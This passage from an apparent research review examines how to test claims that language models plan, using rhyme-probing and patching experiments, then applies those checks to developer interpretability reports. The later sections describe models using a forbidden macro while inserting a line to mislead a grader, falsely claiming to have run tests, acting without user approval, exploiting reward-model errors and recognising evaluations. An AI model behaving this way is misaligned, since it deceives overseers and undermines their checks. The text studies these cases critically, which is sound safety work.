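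Among the open models, Gemma-3-27B has the strongest evidence for meeting the stricter standard, which requires the steps to depend on the state too. Patching shows that the model's state at the line break affects the rhyme, and Maar and colleagues found that steering there also changes the words leading up to the rhyme. In the smaller Gemma2 9B, they found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line while the model writes the second. In four couplets, copying only those heads' outputs from a steered run reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering's effect on the next word.

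### A larger model and longer texts

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) returned to the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and newer Anthropic model. They trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in that description, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between the two.

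When the steering was strong enough, it worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common. Some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that they may have steered at the wrong layer, that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be imperfect. Opus 4.6's unedited line was also identical to the one published for Haiku in 2025. That line may have been in Opus's training data, and if Opus was recalling it, the result is a poor test of how the model composes new lines. Testing new couplets would avoid this problem.

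How far ahead a model prepares may depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a short planning horizon for a grammar task and a longer one for a path-finding task, though it did not test this by changing the models' activations.

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each. Another language model marked the main events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's inner state, a relationship or the outside world. Probes at the end of one event predicted the types of at least the next four better than the overall frequencies did, but they clearly outperformed predictions from the text alone only for the next event.

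The researchers then steered towards or away from events that change relationships. In OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, steering towards these events at one strong setting raised their share by 17 percentage points, and steering away lowered it by 24. A random edit of the same size also lowered the share, so part of the decrease didn't depend on the chosen direction. At twice that strength the changes were larger, but 7 of the 100 stories steered towards such events contained no events at all.

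Gemma had the most accurate probes of the four models, but steering it at high strengths in either direction reduced the share of these events and made much of the text incoherent. This is another case in which good decoding did not lead to control, although a different layer or method might have worked better.

Even the success with OLMo is not evidence of a plan, because Jung and colleagues applied the edit at every token. Steering every token towards relationships would change the mix of events even in a model that represented nothing beyond the next sentence. A researcher could test for a plan by patching the activations only at the end of one event, then checking whether both the next event and the sentences leading up to it change.

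## Judging a claim that a model is planning: the checks applied to one case

Suppose a researcher reports that a language model plans its rhymes. The report and its figures are invented. The researcher gave the model 1,000 different first lines and had it write a second line for each, always taking the most probable token. The last words of the second lines fall into five equally common rhyme families, so guessing the family would be right 20% of the time. The researcher trained a linear probe on 800 of the couplets to predict the family from the model's activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and tested it on the other 200.

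| Measurement | Original figures | Changed figures |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the activations | 62% | 62% |
| Same probe with shuffled labels | 21% | 21% |
| Probe given only the text | 58% | 30% |
| Patching the line break changes the last word | 4% | 55% |
| Patching also changes the words before it | Rarely | Usually |

### Judging the original figures

The first check is how the researcher chose the 200 test couplets. Each first-line ending, such as "light", should appear in either the training set or the test set, but not both, so that the probe can't succeed just by recognising the word. The claim fails this check if accuracy then falls towards 20%, and passes if it stays near 62%, as we will assume it does.

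With shuffled labels, the probe gets 42 of the 200 couplets right (21%). Guessing would get about 40, so the probe passes this check. A score of 35% would be a failure, because it would mean that something other than the rhyme connects the training and test couplets. This check can't replace the first one, because shuffling the labels couplet by couplet will usually give different labels to two couplets with "light" in the first line. The shuffled probe then can't benefit from the repeated word, even if the real probe did.

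A probe trained on the text alone reaches 58%, which weakens the claim. The activation probe gets 124 couplets right and the text probe gets 116. Suppose that both probes get the same 100 couplets right, only the activation probe gets another 24, and only the text probe gets another 16. If the two probes were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 16 would still happen about 27% of the time.

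The text probe may not be the best text-only method. Suppose the model rhymes in 65% of the couplets. Someone with a pronouncing dictionary could then always guess the first line's rhyme family and be right 65% of the time, which is better than the probe. To pass, the probe would have to clearly outperform the best text-only method the researcher can build.

For the patching test, the researcher replaces the activations at the line break with activations from a couplet in a different family. The last word changes in 8 of 200 cases (4%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 8%). The claim would pass if, in a large share of cases, the new last word came from the other couplet's family and the earlier words suited it. It fails if the last word almost never changes, as here, or if it changes just as often when the inserted activations come from a couplet with the same rhyme.

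The experiment supports only the weakest of the four claims, that the model's activations carry information from which the coming word could be guessed. It doesn't test pre-activation of the next word, because the rhyme is several words away. It also gives no good reason to think that the model represents the later word, since the probe could be detecting the sound of the word the model has just read. Nor does it give evidence of a plan, although the 4% figure doesn't rule one out, because the model could keep another copy of the information elsewhere.

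### Judging the changed figures

Now suppose that the text-only probe reaches only 30%. The activations would then seem to contain something that a simple method can't get from the text, but 30% is oddly low for couplets that usually rhyme. This may be because the text probe works from spelling, which is a poor guide to sound in English ("bough", "cough" and "though" don't rhyme). In that case, the model would have worked out how the first line's last word sounds, which is real computation but concerns a word already in the text. The pronouncing dictionary would still be right 65% of the time.

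The 70 couplets in which the model failed to rhyme can help test whether a probe detects the coming word. If the first line ends in "light" and the model's second line ends in "fear", such a probe should predict the rhyme family of "fear". If it predicts the family of "light" instead, it is detecting the word already written.

The patching result matters more. With the prompt unchanged, replacing the activations at the line break changes the ending in 55% of cases, so the model must be using something at that position. Before calling it a plan, the researcher needs to know what the endings changed to. The new endings should belong to the rhyme family of the couplet that supplied the activations, and a patch from a couplet with the same rhyme as the original should not change the rhyme.

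The changes to the earlier words need a similar check. When a model always picks the most probable token, one small change early in the line can alter every word after it, whether or not the new words lead towards the new rhyme. To test whether they do, the researcher could delete the first line and have the unpatched model finish the patched second line, as Maar and colleagues did with their steered lines. If the model produces the new rhyme more often than it does after the original words, the changed words lead towards it.

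If the case passes these tests, the two stronger claims still hold: the state at the line break represents something about a later word, and both that word and the steps towards it depend on the state. But the plan may be only for a sound, since nothing in the case shows that the model had settled on "rabbit" rather than "habit". In the 45% of couplets where patching changed nothing, the model may have had no plan, or it may have stored the plan in more than one place.

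### When the probe finds nothing

Suppose instead that the probe gets 22%, about the same as guessing. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model has no plan, because a linear probe can only add up weighted activations. Imagine two activations, *a* and *b*, that are each +1 or −1, independently and equally often. The model rhymes with "light" when they have the same sign and with "fear" when they differ. If *r* is +1 for "light" and −1 for "fear", then *r* = *ab*, and:

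E(*ra*) = E(*a*²*b*) = E(*b*) = 0

The same is true of *b*. Neither activation correlates with the rhyme, so a linear probe trained in the usual way finds no useful weights, even though the two activations together determine the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their method of describing activations in words might pick up such nonlinear information, which linear probes can miss.

The probe may also be in the wrong place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Descriptions of activations from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model bias. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular habits that the training had produced, but not the bias itself, so someone who looked only at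 that layer would have missed the model's objective.

Patching can fail in the same way. In the carrot couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried replacing the whole activation at the line break with one rebuilt from the edited "mouse" description. This had no effect in Claude Opus 4.6. In Haiku, it consistently produced "mouse", but there they used the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already located the plan, whereas for Opus they had no earlier result showing which layer to use.

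A failed probe is more informative if the same kind of probe succeeds at predicting something the activations are known to contain. The researcher could train one on the same 800 couplets to predict which of five topics the first line is about. If it gets 95%, a shortage of data is less likely to explain the 22%, and this layer and position probably contain no simple linear record of the rhyme. The model could still have a record elsewhere or in another form.

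### Which checks carry over from brain research

| Check | Pass | Failure | Relation to brain research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training and test texts | Accuracy holds for new first-line endings | Accuracy falls towards chance | Transfers directly |
| Shuffled labels | Accuracy near chance | Accuracy well above chance | Transfers directly |
| Unlike contexts with the same ending | The probe predicts the shared ending | The probe follows the topic instead | Transfers directly |
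| Text-only baseline | The probe clearly beats it | The two do about equally well | Needs changing |
| Same code before and during the word | A probe trained at the rhyme word works at the line break | It works only at the rhyme word, which is inconclusive | Needs changing |
| Untrained copy of the network | The trained network does clearly better | The two do about equally well | No equivalent |
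| Patching | The new rhyme appears, and earlier words lead to it | Nothing changes, or any patch has the same effect | No equivalent in listening studies |

The checks that transfer directly are about statistics or the choice of materials, so they work the same way on activity from neurons or a network. Shuffling is simpler for couplets than for brain recordings, because couplets are separate texts and the researcher doesn't have to preserve slow drifts in a recording.

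The text-only baseline needs changing because a model's activations can't contain more information about the coming word than the text does. Comparing the two only shows which one lets a simple method predict the word more easily. The test for a shared code needs changing because a model's activations have a layer as well as a position. A researcher who trains a probe where the model writes "rabbit" and tests it at the line break also has to try different pairs of layers.

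Nobody can reset a listener's brain to its state before the listener learned a language, or patch its activity. Surgeons can disrupt speech by electrically stimulating the cortex, but that is closer to adding noise to a model's layer than to patching.

### What developers report about unstated intentions

Developers now make related claims about much more serious matters than rhyme. Anthropic publishes readings of its models' internal activity in system cards, the reports that accompany the models. Many of these readings come from natural language autoencoders, the method Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to edit "rabbit" into "mouse".

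In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions of the model's activations mentioned a grader and presented the added line as a way to mislead it, although the model wrote nothing about a grader or about misleading one. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, describes the model as thinking about how to avoid detection.

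Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 applies the method more systematically. A Claude-based investigator compared transcripts with descriptions of the model's activations to find where they differed. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them. In one example, the model could not run code but told a user that one version of a game strategy "wins decisively" in its tests. The descriptions at those words included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". In other transcripts, the model appeared to believe that the user had approved an action when they had not.

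In the pattern closest to a claim about planning, the model reasons at length about whether to take a harmful action, but the readings suggest that it had already decided. If so, the written reasoning didn't produce the decision. Anthropic says that none of the patterns indicates a significant misalignment concern and that earlier models showed similar ones.

The rhyme checks suggest how far to trust the reading that the model decided early. Most of the transcripts came from an early snapshot of the model, and Anthropic chose them because its monitoring had flagged the behaviour as concerning. If the model took the harmful action in all the transcripts examined, a method that always output "already decided" would fit every one. A fair test would include transcripts where the model considered the action and then declined. The prompt may also make the action likely, so researchers should test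 whether a text-only method can predict it from the same point. The section reports no experiment in which researchers removed the apparent decision to see whether the model acted differently.

Timing also matters, because a state that appears during an action is not evidence of an earlier intention. In the June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports, based on interpretability analyses, that the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it engages in them. This claim is about what the model represents during those actions, so it does not establish that the model planned them.

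Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied this timing check to a case that looked like deception. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a rigged calculation tool that returned 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations mentioned deception, but only at the answer itself, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. They checked this with a second method, which traces how features contribute to an output. It showed that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 before calling the tool, and that it relied more on that answer than on the tool's result.

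### How Anthropic validated the readings

The descriptions come from a full language model, which may add things that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often make false statements about the text. Statements are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than specific details, and when they recur at several positions. But the researchers could check only statements about the text, because nobody has an independent way to know what a model intends.

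One way around this is to study a model whose objective is known. Automated investigators that could read activation descriptions worked out why the deliberately mistrained Haiku behaved as it did, even without access to its training data. This is encouraging, but the model that wrote the descriptions started as a copy of that Haiku, so they could reflect what it had already learned about reward-model biases as well as the activation itself.

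Most of the quantitative validation is about evaluation awareness, meaning that a model represents its situation as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random positions from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a transcript as showing awareness if the description at any position referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

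Counting any one of 50 positions makes the result sensitive to rare errors. If each description wrongly mentions a test with probability *q*, and the errors are independent, the chance of flagging a transcript by mistake is:

1 − (1 − *q*)⁵⁰

An error rate of 0.1% per description gives a false alarm in about 5% of transcripts, and an error rate of 1% gives one in about 39%. Errors seem to have been rare in the real coding sessions, but they could be more common in text that resembles an exam. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the percentages are useful for comparing conditions, not for estimating how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

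They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all of them, though several differences were within the noise. A text-only baseline might show the same pattern, since another grader often judged the rewritten prompts more realistic. In a third test, they steered the model towards or away from representing its situation as a test, and the readings moved in the expected direction. This is good evidence that the descriptions respond to the activations, but it doesn't show how much the model's awareness affects its behavior.

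An experiment with numbers comes closer to testing that. Opus 4.6's instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took an activation from the instructions, changed "reward" to "penalty" in its description, and steered the model at that one position with the resulting difference. This produced odd answers more often than a random edit did, and every answer was still a number. Unlike the "mouse" edit, this one didn't insert the answer itself, so it is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and apparently didn't replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

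*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Mythos Preview's assessment, explains that Anthropic also used gradient attribution to find which features mattered for an output. The summary lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Gradient attribution estimates how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly, so it falls between reading a state and changing it. The estimate is more relevant to a causal claim than a probe's accuracy, but it can be wrong for larger changes, and a feature's label is still an interpretation.

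A model can also represent that it is being tested without changing its behaviour much. In the June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, but that evaluation awareness has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the newest figures, in which 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 is supposed to mean that the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. But a judge model assigns the score after examining the transcript and the readings, so the score can't establish that the model would have chosen differently without the awareness. cheema objects that the system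 card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness affects the model's choices. Anthropic could estimate this by suppressing the awareness just before the choice in each of these transcripts, letting the model continue, and comparing how often the choice changes with how often it changes after a random edit of the same size.
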